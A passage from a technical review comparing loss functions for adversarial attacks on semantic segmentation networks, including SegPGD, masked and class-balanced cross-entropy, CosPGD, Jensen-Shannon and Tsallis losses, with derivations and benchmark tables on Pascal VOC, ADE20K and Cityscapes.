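Measurements provide better support for SegPGD. On the eight models that Gu and colleagues tested, it reached a lower mIoU than PGD for the same number of iterations, though the difference varied by model. With 100 iterations on Pascal VOC, a PSPNet trained on three-step PGD attacks had an mIoU of 13.9% under PGD and 9.7% under SegPGD. For a PSPNet trained on seven-step attacks, the figures were 17.0% and 16.2%.

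### Masked cross-entropy and pixels that flip back

Masked cross-entropy (MCE) applies the yes-or-no test in its purest form. Croce and colleagues define the loss at a pixel as

L_MCE = −log p_y if the predicted class is correct, and 0 otherwise.

Attacks on mIoU use a balanced variant, which also weights each pixel by how rare its class is. Masked cross-entropy is the same loss as SegPGD with λ = 0, which Gu and colleagues had already tested in an untargeted attack within an l-infinity bound and rejected. Croce and colleagues are therefore not quite right when they write that it was unexplored for such attacks.

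The masked loss is discontinuous at the decision boundary. With two classes, a pixel's loss rises to log 2, or about 0.69, as p_y falls towards 1/2, then drops to zero when the label changes. With 21 classes, the drop can be as large as log 21, or about 3.0. In the three-pixel example, the masked loss is 0.65 while B is correct and 0.05 once it has flipped, so flipping B lowers the loss that the attack is meant to increase. An image in which every pixel is about to flip has a higher masked loss than one in which every pixel is misclassified, because misclassified pixels contribute zero.

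The masked loss is therefore useful for choosing a direction but misleading as a measure of progress. Plain PGD can use it unchanged because it needs only the gradient. APGD also uses the loss value, so Croce and colleagues apply the mask only when computing the gradient.

The other risk is that pixels flip back, because the steps still affect a pixel after it drops out of the sum. Suppose a colour value influences only pixels A and B, and raising it narrows the true class's lead at B but widens it at A. While B is correct, B contributes +0.45 to the sum and A contributes −0.05, so the attack raises the value and B flips. The sum is then just A's −0.05, so the attack lowers the value and B regains its correct label. The two steps can alternate until the iterations run out, and whether B ends up wrong depends on the direction of the last step.

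SegPGD can break this cycle. If B has just flipped and has a p_y of 0.45, its influence is 0.55, and the sum is λ · 0.55 − (1 − λ) · 0.05, which is positive once λ exceeds 1/12. With T = 20, this holds from step 5 on. The attack then keeps B misclassified and gives up progress on pixel A, which it was unlikely to flip anyway.

Another way to protect B is to use a stricter test for dropping pixels. *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2023) sets the loss to zero only where the network gives the wrong class a probability of at least 75%, because a less confident mistake could accidentally shift back to the correct class. B would then stay in the sum after flipping, until the wrong class led by log 3, or about 1.1, in the logits. If later steps pushed it back below 75%, it would rejoin the sum while still wrong, so it would hover around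 the 75% mark instead of the decision boundary. The drawback is that the attack uses some of its effort on pixels that are already wrong.

### Why two papers disagree about masking

Gu and colleagues found that masking worked less well than a rising λ. Croce and colleagues, however, found it the best of five single attacks, including SegPGD, at lowering pixel accuracy in 11 of 18 settings (six models at three radii each). By the rounded figures in their comparison, masking is strictly best in ten settings and tied for best in two. The pattern across radii is clearer than the count, because masking was best or tied for best at the largest radius tried on each model.

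The table gives the pixel accuracy (in percent) of their three most robust models in this comparison after each attack, with SegPGD before the slash and masked cross-entropy after it.

| Radius | UPerNet, Pascal VOC | UPerNet, ADE20K | Segmenter, ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.7 / 89.2 | 55.9 / 56.8 | 57.3 / 56.9 |
| 8/255 | 74.2 / 74.0 | 28.5 / 28.5 | 38.5 / 36.2 |
| 12/255 | 45.3 / 31.5 | 5.5 / 3.7 | 17.4 / 10.5 |

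Croce and colleagues conjecture that this is explained by how far the flipped pixels are from the decision boundary. At a large radius, the attack can push wrong pixels so far past the boundary that they rarely become correct again, and the mask lets it concentrate on the few that are still correct. At a small radius, many wrong pixels stay close to the boundary and could become correct again if the attack ignores them, so a loss that balances all the pixels does better.

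The weights support the first half of the conjecture. In the earlier image, with 90% of its pixels like C and 10% like B, the pixels still worth attacking have about 13% of the influence under SegPGD at λ = 0.25. Their share falls to about 5% by the end of SegPGD's schedule, the same as under plain cross-entropy. Under the mask, they have all the influence. The second half of the conjecture depends on how often pixels flip back at each radius, which Croce and colleagues don't report. They say only that the conjecture is in line with their results.

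The conjecture doesn't explain the result of Gu and colleagues, though. They worked at a radius of 8/255 with models that have little robustness there. For example, 100 iterations of PGD reduced the mIoU of their normally trained PSPNet on Pascal VOC to 3.4%. Under the conjecture, masking should do well in these conditions. The choice of score doesn't explain the result either. Gu and colleagues measured mIoU, but masking also gave a lower mIoU than SegPGD in 15 of the 18 settings tested by Croce and colleagues.

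A more likely cause is the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into steps. Gu and colleagues used PGD with a fixed step of 0.01, which is about 2.5 colour levels, or nearly a third of the radius. Steps that large can easily carry a pixel back across a boundary it has just crossed, and they don't shrink as the attack proceeds. Croce and colleagues ran masked cross-entropy in APGD, which can shorten its steps, and started from a larger radius that they then reduced. Both changes should make pixels less likely to flip back, because shorter late steps disturb them less and a larger starting radius lets the attack first push them further past the boundary.

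The table is also weaker evidence for masking than it looks, because the attacks used different optimisers. Croce and colleagues gave SegPGD the same 300 iterations but ran it with plain PGD. They chose its step sizes by a small search at 4/255 and 8/255 and extrapolated the rest, including the one for 12/255, where masking has its largest lead. Some of the 13.8-point gap between the two attacks on the Pascal VOC model may therefore come from the optimiser or a poorly tuned step size rather than the loss. Running SegPGD's schedule in APGD, with the same reduction of the radius, would separate these effects.

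The same caution applies to the comparison with ALMA prox on 160 Pascal VOC images. At a radius of 32/255, APGD with masked cross-entropy made a robust UPerNet misclassify at least 99% of the pixels in every image, while ALMA prox failed to do so on 77% of the images. The two attacks performed similarly on a normally trained UPerNet.

SegPGD's rising λ is the safer choice for an evaluator limited to plain PGD with a fixed step, because it guards against misclassified pixels becoming correct again. The evidence favours masked cross-entropy when the evaluator uses APGD and a radius large enough to make most pixels misclassified.

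## Weighting pixels by confidence: CosPGD, Jensen-Shannon and Tsallis losses

CosPGD, the Jensen-Shannon loss and the Tsallis loss each multiply a pixel's cross-entropy gradient by a weight that changes gradually with the true-class probability p_y. The weight is largest when p_y is near 1 and approaches zero as p_y does. A yes-or-no test of whether the pixel is classified correctly would give the same weight to a pixel that the attack has only just flipped and to one that the model gets wrong with 98% confidence. It would also treat barely correct pixels the same as confidently correct ones.

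### How a gradual weight stops pixels from flipping back

The simplest gradual weight is p_y. With two classes, it changes a pixel's influence from 1 − p_y to p_y(1 − p_y), which is largest at the decision boundary, p_y = 1/2, and decreases on both sides.

In the earlier example, masked cross-entropy could alternate between pixels A and B, which needed opposite changes to the same colour value. With the weight p_y, B's influence is about 0.25 both just before it flips (p_y = 0.55) and just after (p_y = 0.45), while A's is 0.05. The attack therefore keeps lowering B's p_y until it reaches 0.05, where the two pixels balance. Under masking, A outweighs B once B's p_y falls to 1/2. Under plain cross-entropy, A outweighs B only when B's p_y is above 0.95, so never while B is misclassified.

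This margin protects B, but the attack uses steps on a pixel that is already misclassified to create it. The three losses differ mainly in how far past the decision boundary they keep pushing pixels.

### CosPGD: the untargeted and targeted forms

Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, take the weight from the angle between two vectors. One is the pixel's softmax output p. The other is the one-hot label e_y, which has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. The cosine of the angle between them is

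w = (p · e_y) / (‖p‖ ‖e_y‖) = p_y / ‖p‖

where ‖p‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. The untargeted attack is PGD with the loss Σ w · (−log p_y), summed over the pixels.

The pixel from the softmax example has probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so ‖p‖ is 0.71. Its weight is 0.93 if it shows road, as predicted, and 0.13 if it shows a car.

The cosine depends on both p_y and how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong classes. With 21 classes and a p_y of 0.3, a pixel is misclassified and has a weight of 0.39 if the other 0.7 is all on one class, but is correctly classified and has a weight of 0.89 if the 0.7 is spread evenly over the other twenty. A misclassified pixel always has a weight below 1/√2, or about 0.71, because at least one wrong class has a higher probability than the true one. The formula compares the attacked output with the correct label,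 although Matyasko and colleagues describe it as comparing the original and attacked outputs.

For a targeted attack, y contains the labels the attacker wants, so a high cosine means that the attack is succeeding at that pixel. The weight becomes 1 − w, and the attack moves down the gradient:

xₜ₊₁ = clip( Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇ Σ (1 − w) · (−log p_y)) ) )

Plain cross-entropy already works better in a targeted attack than in an untargeted one, because a pixel's influence, 1 − p_y, shrinks as the pixel approaches its target. The CosPGD weight makes it shrink sooner. With two classes, the weight reduces the influence of a pixel that has just reached its target (p_y = 0.55) from 0.45 to 0.10, but that of a pixel far from its target (p_y = 0.02) only from 0.98 to 0.96.

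The targeted form of CosPGD also works for optical flow, which estimates how each pixel moves between two video frames. On KITTI 2015 road scenes, 40 iterations of CosPGD brought the RAFT network's output to an average of 4.8 pixels from a target of no motion, compared with 7.3 for PGD.

### Does the gradient pass through the weight?

The CosPGD weight w depends on the image, so there are two ways to compute the gradient. The attacker can treat w as a constant within each iteration, so that it only rescales each pixel's cross-entropy gradient, or can differentiate the whole product w · (−log p_y). The published update formula has the weight inside the gradient, and Agnihotri and colleagues call the objective fully differentiable, which suggests the second method. But their explanation that the weight makes the update emphasise pixels that are still correct fits the first better.

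The choice matters for the untargeted attack because −log p_y rises as p_y falls, while w shrinks. With two classes, their product is largest at a p_y of about 0.415. An attack that differentiates the whole product therefore raises p_y towards 0.415 for every pixel below that value. These pixels stay misclassified because 0.415 is below the decision boundary at 1/2, but raising their p_y doesn't help the attack and may work against other pixels.

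For the three-pixel example, the table gives the derivative of each pixel's loss with respect to the lead of its true-class logit. A negative value means the attack reduces that lead, as intended.

| | Pixel A (p_y = 0.95) | Pixel B (p_y = 0.55) | Pixel C (p_y = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant weight | −0.050 | −0.348 | −0.020 |
| Differentiated weight | −0.050 | −0.163 | +0.060 |

Differentiating the weight halves the gradient for pixel B, which is the easiest to flip, and gives pixel C a gradient in the wrong direction that is larger than pixel A's in the right direction. Treating the weight as a constant is therefore safer, and it is worth checking that a CosPGD implementation detaches it from the gradient computation. Even with the weight detached, the product falls as wrong pixels become more wrong, which can mislead an optimiser that relies on loss values.

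### Softmax or sigmoid

Croce and colleagues describe CosPGD with the sigmoid function, but the final version of the CosPGD paper uses softmax. The sigmoid maps each logit u_k separately to 1/(1 + exp(−u_k)). For the road pixel's logits of 2, 1 and 0, this gives 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. The weight is then 0.71 if the pixel shows road and 0.40 if it shows a car, so the misclassified pixel gets more than half the weight of the correct one, compared with about a seventh under softmax.

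Agnihotri and colleagues ran the sigmoid and softmax versions in APGD for 300 iterations on the robust Pascal VOC UPerNet that Croce and colleagues released. At a radius of 12/255, the sigmoid version left 47.4% of pixels correct and the softmax version left 34.6%. At 4/255, the two were within 0.1 points of each other.

Croce and colleagues reported 56.6% for CosPGD on their UPerNet at 12/255, using their own implementation in plain PGD. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence of how CosPGD performs with softmax and a better optimiser. Matyasko and colleagues, who ran every attack in APGD, also obtained 34.6%.

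### What the smoothness proposition establishes

Agnihotri and colleagues argue that SegPGD's yes-or-no weights make the direction of the attack fluctuate, and that a smooth weight should let it converge faster. They support this with a proposition. For any two outputs f and f′ at a pixel, there is a constant d such that

|w(f) − w(f′)| ≤ d · ‖f − f′‖

The weight is Lipschitz continuous in the logits, so a small change in the logits can change it only a little. With two classes, the weight changes by at most about 0.39 when the true class's logit lead over the other class changes by 1. A mask, by contrast, can jump from 1 to 0 after an arbitrarily small change in that lead.

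The proof infers the inequality from the fact that softmax and the cosine are continuously differentiable, which isn't enough in general. For example, x² is continuously differentiable, but its rate of change is unbounded. The proposition also assumes that the normalised output has length 1, but softmax makes the entries add up to 1, not their squares. The inequality does hold for softmax, because softmax has a bounded rate of change and the length of its output never falls below 1/√K.

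The proposition doesn't imply faster convergence, though. The gradient with respect to the image also contains the factor ∇ₓu, which depends on the network and which the proposition doesn't cover. PGD then keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so a tiny change can still reverse the step for a colour value whose gradient is close to zero. The proposition also has no bearing on how many pixels end up misclassified.

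Measurements on a DeepLabV3 give the argument some support. Over 100 iterations, the difference between successive gradients was largest for PGD, grew steadily for SegPGD and stayed stable for CosPGD. The gradient also changed direction least often under CosPGD. The second finding is more useful because the size of a gradient difference depends on the scale of the loss, which does not affect PGD's steps.

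### CosPGD and SegPGD by number of iterations

The main experiments in the CosPGD paper use Pascal VOC with SegPGD's radius of about 8/255 and fixed step size. The table gives the mIoU (in percent) of two normally trained models, under SegPGD before the slash and under CosPGD after it.

| Iterations | PSPNet | DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.19 / 7.03 | 6.76 / 4.44 |
| 5 | 4.70 / 2.15 | 4.86 / 1.84 |
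| 10 | 2.72 / 0.41 | 3.84 / 0.69 |
| 20 | 1.82 / 0.04 | 3.31 / 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.83 / <0.01 | 2.15 / <0.01 |

Ten iterations of CosPGD did more damage than 100 of SegPGD, and an iteration takes about the same time in both. In one example image, PGD and SegPGD made the model assign most pixels to a single class that was present in the image, so the pixels that belonged to that class were still labeled correctly. CosPGD changed the labels of those pixels too.

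By mIoU, CosPGD ranks PSPNet above DeepLabV3 after three and five iterations and reverses the order only at ten, whereas SegPGD reverses it at five. These results don't support Agnihotri and colleagues' further conclusion that CosPGD correctly identifies DeepLabV3 as the more robust model even with few iterations, while SegPGD needs at least five.

Since both models are undefended and fail at perturbations far smaller than 8/255, these results mostly measure how quickly each attack works. The robust UPerNet is a harder test. The next table gives its pixel accuracy (in percent) when both attacks use APGD, again with SegPGD first.

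| Iterations | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.2 / 76.4 | 58.1 / 55.3 | 45.0 / 41.4 |
| 30 | 75.1 / 74.4 | 48.3 / 42.1 | 28.3 / 18.3 |
| 100 | 73.5 / 73.3 | 39.3 / 36.0 | 16.3 / 10.7 |
| 300 | 72.9 / 72.8 | 35.9 / 34.6 | 12.2 / 8.8 |

CosPGD is still ahead everywhere, but at 300 iterations its lead is only 0.1 points at 8/255 and 1.2 at 12/255. By mIoU, however, SegPGD is slightly stronger at both radii after 300 iterations, with 38.7% against CosPGD's 39.5% at 8/255 and 11.3% against 12.7% at 12/255. CosPGD is therefore most useful when the evaluator can run only a few iterations. It also has no schedule, so the evaluator can stop it at any point without setting the number of iterations in advance.

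The SegPGD column also helps show how much of masked cross-entropy's advantage came from the optimiser. At 12/255, SegPGD reaches 45.3% with plain PGD and 35.9% with APGD, and Matyasko and colleagues also obtained the latter figure. The optimiser therefore accounts for about two thirds of the 13.8-point gap between SegPGD with plain PGD and masked cross-entropy, and the loss accounts for about a third.

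### The Jensen-Shannon loss

Croce and colleagues arrived at a gradual weight by replacing cross-entropy with a different measure of how far the prediction is from the label. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a probability distribution a from another distribution b is Σ a_k log(a_k/b_k). The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two distributions through their midpoint. For the prediction p and the one-hot label e_y, the midpoint is m = (p + e_y)/2, and the loss is

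L_JS = ½ · [ KL(p ‖ m) + KL(e_y ‖ m) ]

For each wrong class, m_k is half of p_k, so the class adds p_k log 2 to the first divergence. The true class has m_y = (1 + p_y)/2. After substituting these values, only p_y remains:

L_JS = ½ · [ 2 log 2 + p_y log p_y − (1 + p_y) log(1 + p_y) ]

This is 0 when p_y is 1 and rises to log 2, or about 0.69, as p_y approaches 0.

The gradient with respect to the logits follows in two steps. Differentiating with respect to p_y gives ½ log( p_y/(1 + p_y) ). The derivative of p_y with respect to a logit u_t is p_y(δ_yt − p_t), where δ_yt is 1 if t is the true class and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two gives

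∂L_JS/∂u_t = ½ · p_y · log( p_y/(1 + p_y) ) · (δ_yt − p_t)

The cross-entropy derivative is p_t − δ_yt, so the Jensen-Shannon gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by the weight ½ · p_y · log( (1 + p_y)/p_y ). This weight is 0.35 at p_y = 1, 0.27 at 1/2 and 0.04 at 0.02. As p_y approaches 0, the logarithm grows without limit, but p_y shrinks faster, so the weight and the whole gradient approach 0. Here the weighted gradient is the exact gradient of a loss, so there is no need to decide whether to differentiate the weight.

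Croce and colleagues point out that a vanishing gradient at p_y = 0 would be a serious fault in a loss for image classification. Confident mistakes are the most important ones to correct in training, and this loss gives them almost no gradient. When attacking a segmentation model, however, the confident mistakes are the pixels where the attack has already succeeded, so reducing their influence gives the other pixels more.

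With two classes, a pixel has the most influence under this loss when its p_y is about 0.32, where it is already misclassified. The attack therefore pushes hardest on pixels that it has recently flipped. In the example with pixels A and B, it would keep pushing B until B's p_y was below 0.01.

If Croce and colleagues' conjecture about radius is right, the Jensen-Shannon loss should do best at small radii. They ran the Jensen-Shannon loss and masked cross-entropy with the same APGD procedure on six robust models. At 4/255, the Jensen-Shannon loss left fewer pixels correct on all six, by 0.4 to 1.5 points. Results were mixed at 8/255, and at 12/255 masked cross-entropy did better on all six, by 0.7 to 7.8 points. This is better evidence for the conjecture than the comparison with SegPGD, because only the loss differs.

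Even with an upper limit on the loss, the perturbation with the highest loss may not cause the most errors. The earlier example compared getting two pixels wrong (p_y of 0.4 each) with getting only one wrong (p_y of 0.01 and 0.9). The Jensen-Shannon loss is higher for the second option, at 0.70 against 0.55, as cross-entropy was.

### The Tsallis loss and its parameter q

Matyasko and colleagues use a family of losses, the Tsallis cross-entropy, in which a single number q sets how quickly the weight falls:

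L_q = (1 − p_y^(1−q)) / (1 − q), for q ≠ 1

The Tsallis loss is 1 − p_y at q = 0. It approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 1, because p_y^(1−q) is then close to 1 + (1 − q) log p_y. For any q below 1, the loss can't exceed 1/(1 − q).

The derivative of L_q with respect to p_y is −p_y^(−q), which equals the cross-entropy derivative, −1/p_y, multiplied by p_y^(1−q). The rest of the chain rule is the same for both losses, so the gradient of L_q at the logits is the cross-entropy gradient weighted by p_y^(1−q). This weight is p_y at q = 0, p_y² at q = −1 and p_y³ at q = −2.

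To find which pixels have the most influence, Matyasko and colleagues take the lower bound on the length of the cross-entropy gradient and multiply it by the weight. Apart from a constant, this gives p_y^(1−q) · (1 − p_y). Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives (1 − q)/p_y = 1/(1 − p_y), and hence a peak at

p_y* = (1 − q)/(2 − q)

A lower bound may not peak where the quantity itself does. With two classes, the peaks coincide because the bound is exact. With more classes, the gradient's length is between 1 and √2 times 1 − p_y, as shown earlier, so the weighted length is between 1 and √2 times p_y^(1−q) · (1 − p_y), and the formula remains a good guide.

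In the example with two possible perturbations, L_0 is higher for the one with two errors, at 1.20 versus 1.09. But it is also higher when both pixels have a p_y of 0.55, which flips neither, than when they have 0.3 and 0.95, which flips one. Any smooth loss misranks some perturbations like this, because changes in p_y can raise it without affecting a label.

### The three losses on one scale

The weights change the shares of influence in the three-pixel example as follows:

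| Loss | Pixel A (p_y = 0.95) | Pixel B (p_y = 0.55) | Pixel C (p_y = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy (q = 1) | 3% | 30% | 66% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| CosPGD, constant weight | 12% | 83% | 5% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 9% | 70% | 21% |
| Tsallis, q = 0.5 | 9% | 64% | 27% |
| Tsallis, q = 0 | 15% | 79% | 6% |
| Tsallis, q = −1 | 25% | 75% | 0.2% |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 36% | 64% | <0.1% |

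The Jensen-Shannon loss is close to the Tsallis loss with q = 0.5, and CosPGD is close to the Tsallis loss with q = 0. The losses in each pair also have similar measured strength. On the robust Pascal VOC UPerNet, at radii of 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255, Matyasko and colleagues report pixel accuracies of 88.7%, 74.0% and 38.4% for Jensen-Shannon and 88.8%, 73.9% and 38.5% for q = 0.5. The corresponding accuracies are 88.8%, 73.1% and 34.6% for CosPGD and 88.9%, 73.1% and 34.2% for q = 0. On this model, the origin of a loss seems to matter much less than how quickly its weight falls with p_y.

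A lower q shifts influence from pixel C to pixels A and B. This helps if the radius is large enough to flip very confident pixels like A. If it isn't, the influence shifted to A is wasted, as it was on C.

Maag and Fischer's uncertainty-weighted losses drop a pixel once a wrong class reaches 75%. Among the remaining pixels, they give more weight to those where the network is unsure, which shifts weight from A to B. CosPGD, Jensen-Shannon and Tsallis weights all shift it from B to A, relative to plain cross-entropy. The uncertainty weights therefore suit an attacker who wants the easiest pixels first.

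### No single best q

Matyasko and colleagues tested six constant values of q on one robust model per dataset. The table gives the Segmenter's pixel accuracy (in percent) on ADE20K and the p_y at which each loss peaks.

| q | Peak | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.80 | 59.4 | 40.3 | 11.7 |
| −2 | 0.75 | 58.5 | 38.5 | 10.8 |
| −1 | 0.67 | 57.4 | 36.2 | 9.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.1 | 34.5 | 10.2 |
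| 0.5 | 0.33 | 55.8 | 34.9 | 11.6 |
| 1 (cross-entropy) | 0 | 57.1 | 39.9 | 20.3 |

The best q falls from 0.5 to 0 and then to −1 as the radius grows, and it does the same on the Pascal VOC UPerNet. This is consistent with masking, which also did best at large radii. Plain cross-entropy is never the best here, but at 4/255 it beats all three negative values of q, so a badly chosen q can be worse than no reweighting.

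The pattern is different on Cityscapes, where the model is a much less robust PSPNet and the radii are 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. The best values of q for pixel accuracy are −2, −1 and −1, although the attack at the smallest radius leaves 63% of pixels correct, more than the attack on the Segmenter does at 4/255. So an evaluator can't choose q just from the share of pixels that survive. The best q can also depend on the score. At 0.25/255, q = −2 gives the lowest pixel accuracy and q = 0 the lowest mIoU.

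Keeping the most damaging result for each image across the runs gives a stronger attack than any single q. At 12/255 on the Pascal VOC UPerNet, it lowers pixel accuracy from 31.5% to 27.2%. Matyasko and colleagues take this as a sign that different values of q expose different vulnerable pixels. That is plausible, but the combined attack also uses several times as much computation, and choosing the best of several attempts would help somewhat even if they all used the same q.

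### Sweeping q during the attack

Matyasko and colleagues increase q linearly during each run so that they don't have to choose a value for each model and radius. They tried six schedules, starting at −3, −2 or −1 and ending at 0.5 or 1, and ranked them on validation images for every dataset and radius. The schedule from −2 to 1 had the best average rank, and TsallisPGD is APGD with this schedule.

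In a run of 300 iterations, q reaches −1 after 100 iterations, 0 after 200 and 0.5 after 250. Over the run, the p_y at which a pixel has the most influence falls from 0.75 to 0. TsallisPGD therefore starts by focusing on confident pixels and ends with plain cross-entropy, much as SegPGD starts by focusing on correct pixels and ends with almost equal weights. But TsallisPGD keeps the influence of flipped pixels low for longer. In the three-pixel example, pixel C has 40% of the influence halfway through SegPGD and only 1% halfway through TsallisPGD. Both methods need the number of iterations to be set in advance.

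The table compares the sweep with the best constant q for each model and radius, by pixel accuracy (in percent).

| Model | Radii | Best constant q | Sweep from −2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 (/255) | 63.2, 27.8, 4.1 | 62.9, 27.3, 4.1 |
| UPerNet, Pascal VOC | 4, 8, 12 (/255) | 88.8, 73.1, 31.5 | 88.7, 72.8, 30.7 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | 4, 8, 12 (/255) | 55.8, 34.5, 9.8 | 55.4, 34.0, 9.1 |

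The sweep matches or beats the best constant q in all nine cases, by at most 0.8 points. These gains are uncertain because the figures come from two separate sets of runs. Plain cross-entropy should score the same in both sets, but its scores differ by up to 1.6 points. In practice, the sweep gives the evaluator about the strength of the best constant q without the need to run six attacks to find it.

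## Attacking mean intersection-over-union instead of pixel accuracy

mIoU gives rare classes as much weight as common ones, so the attack that leaves the fewest pixels correct does not always give the lowest mIoU. Suppose a model correctly labels all 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels in the earlier test set. The table compares two attacks on this model.

| | 30 road pixels become pedestrian | 10 pedestrian pixels become road |
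|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Road IoU | 60/90 = 0.667 | 90/100 = 0.900 |
| Pedestrian IoU | 10/40 = 0.250 | 0/10 = 0 |
| mIoU | 0.458 | 0.450 |

The attack on the pedestrian pixels gives a slightly lower mIoU with a third as many errors.

Each error lowers two IoUs, because the true class loses a true positive and the predicted class gains a false positive. Let U_s be the denominator of the IoU of class s (true positives, false positives and false negatives). Losing a true positive lowers the IoU by 1/U_s. A new false positive increases U_s by one, which lowers the IoU by about IoU_s/U_s, or IoU_s times as much. On the clean images, where the pedestrian IoU is 1, a missed pedestrian pixel lowers it by 0.100 and a false positive lowers it by 0.091. After 30 false positives, the next one lowers it by only 0.006. Each missed pixel lowers the IoU by the same amount as the last,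 because missed pixels leave U_s unchanged.

### Counts pooled over the test set

Both costs depend on U_s, which normally adds up counts from every test image. Missing ten pedestrian pixels in one image lowers the pedestrian IoU from 1 to 0 if the test set has no other pedestrian pixels, but only to 0.99 if it has 1,000 of them. *Combining the Best of Graphical Models and ConvNets for Semantic Segmentation* (2014) therefore describes IoU as a "corpus-level" metric that doesn't decompose over pixels or even images. An attacker could attack one image at a time, holding the counts from all other images fixed, but every later attack would change those counts. The attacker would then have to go through the test set repeatedly, with hundreds of iterations per image each time. Croce and colleagues regard optimising mIoU directly as intractable.

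Computing mIoU separately for each image and averaging the results gives a score that an attacker can target image by image. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) reports this image-wise mIoU alongside pooled mIoU because large objects supply most of a class's pixels and can hide failures on small ones. In the paper's bird photographs, the attacks delete small birds completely but leave more of a large bird. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) also recommends image-level scores as a complement to pooled mIoU, partly to reduce the bias towards large objects.

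Pooled and image-wise mIoU can differ widely under attack. Halmosi and colleagues combined ten attacks at a radius of 8/255 against a robust UPerNet released by Croce and colleagues. The pooled mIoU fell from 72.1% to 32.8%, and the image-wise mIoU fell from 74.1% to 13.2%. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that the model is robust on large objects at the expense of small ones.

Object size is probably only part of the explanation. One of the ten attacks barely changed the pixel accuracy (92.75% to 92.37%) and left the pooled mIoU at 69.1%, yet the image-wise mIoU was only 20.0%. Deleting small objects could hardly lower the image-wise mIoU that far, because the model would still label the background correctly in most images. Stray pixels are a likelier cause. If a class is absent from an image and the model predicts it nowhere, its IoU is 0/0, and the computation presumably skips it. But a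 single stray pixel with that label gives the class an IoU of zero, which counts toward the average. In an image with two classes, each with an IoU of 0.9, stray pixels from three other classes would lower the mIoU from 0.9 to 0.36. Anyone who reports image-wise mIoU should therefore state how absent classes count.

### An upper bound that splits by image

To attack the pooled score, Croce and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that they can lower one image at a time. Let N_s be the number of pixels whose true class is s, which equals TP_s + FN_s. Leaving the false positives out of the denominator can only raise the fraction, so

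IoU_s = TP_s / (TP_s + FP_s + FN_s) ≤ TP_s / (TP_s + FN_s) = TP_s / N_s

The last fraction is the accuracy on class s. Averaging over the K classes and splitting the true positives by image gives

mIoU ≤ (1/K) · Σ_s TP_s / N_s = (1/K) · Σ_i Σ_s TP_si / N_s

where i runs over the test images and TP_si is the number of correct pixels of class s in image i. (The published formula gives K as the upper limit of the sum over images, which is a slip.) The right-hand side is the class-balanced accuracy. An attack can't change N_s, because it depends only on the correct labels. Every correct pixel of class s therefore adds the same amount, 1/(K · N_s), whatever happens in the other images. In the example, a correct pedestrian pixel adds nine times as much as a correct road pixel.

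The attack that turns pedestrians into road has a bound of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, close to the true mIoU of 0.450. For the attack that turns road into pedestrians, the bound is (0.667 + 1)/2 = 0.833, far above the true mIoU of 0.458. The second bound is loose because most of the damage comes from false positives, which class accuracy does not count. *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) says that mIoU replaced class accuracy as a measure of segmentation because of this weakness.

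The bound can also rank perturbations in the wrong order. If the model labels 40 road pixels as pedestrian instead of 30, the mIoU falls to 0.378, below the 0.450 from erasing the pedestrians. But the bound is higher, at 0.778, so an attacker who minimised it would still erase the pedestrians. The problem shrinks as the attack gets stronger. The IoU of a class can't exceed its accuracy, so an attack that drives the class-balanced accuracy to zero also drives the mIoU to zero.

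### The class-balanced masked loss

The bound leads to a small change in masked cross-entropy. Croce and colleagues divide each pixel's loss by the size of its true class:

L = (1/N_y) · (−log p_y) if the predicted class is correct, and 0 otherwise.

They count N_y on the training images so that the attack uses no information from the test set. Each step takes the sign of the gradient, so only the relative sizes of the classes matter.

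In the three-pixel example, plain masking gave the confident pixel A 10% of the influence and the barely correct pixel B 90%. If A shows a pedestrian and B shows road, and road is nine times as common, the balanced loss gives each pixel half of the influence. The attack then weights a pedestrian pixel it may never flip as heavily as a road pixel it could flip easily, so it is likely to leave more pixels correct than plain masking would.

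Croce and colleagues compared five single attacks in 18 settings. The balanced loss gave the lowest mIoU in 15 of them, including two ties. It left more pixels correct than plain masked cross-entropy in 17 settings, and in the other, both losses reduced pixel accuracy to zero. The table shows results in percent for two of the robust models, with plain masking before the slash and the balanced version after it.

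| Model | Radius | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, Pascal VOC | 4/255 | 89.2 / 90.4 | 65.9 / 67.4 |
| | 8/255 | 74.0 / 77.4 | 40.6 / 38.4 |
| | 12/255 | 31.5 / 36.9 | 10.3 / 6.7 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | 4/255 | 56.9 / 57.6 | 17.8 / 15.6 |
| | 8/255 | 36.2 / 37.8 | 8.5 / 5.6 |
| | 12/255 | 10.5 / 11.7 | 2.2 / 1.3 |

APGD optimized both losses with the same procedure, so the class weights account for the difference. The largest gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Over three random seeds on the UPerNet at 12/255, the mean mIoU was 10.2% with plain masking and 6.6% with the balanced loss, with standard deviations of at most 0.2 points.

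The three settings where another attack beat the balanced loss are all on Pascal VOC, each at the smallest radius for its model. On the robust UPerNet at 4/255, the balanced loss was the weakest of the five attacks. This may be because it ignores false positives. While the IoU of a class is still high, a false positive lowers it almost as much as a missed pixel does. On ADE20K, where the robust UPerNet has an mIoU of only 31.7% even on clean images, false positives matter less, and the balanced loss was the strongest attack or tied for strongest at every radius. The explanation doesn't fit the third exception, an adversarially trained PSPNet at 2/255, whose mIoU was already down to 1.0% under the balanced loss and 0.3% under plain masking.

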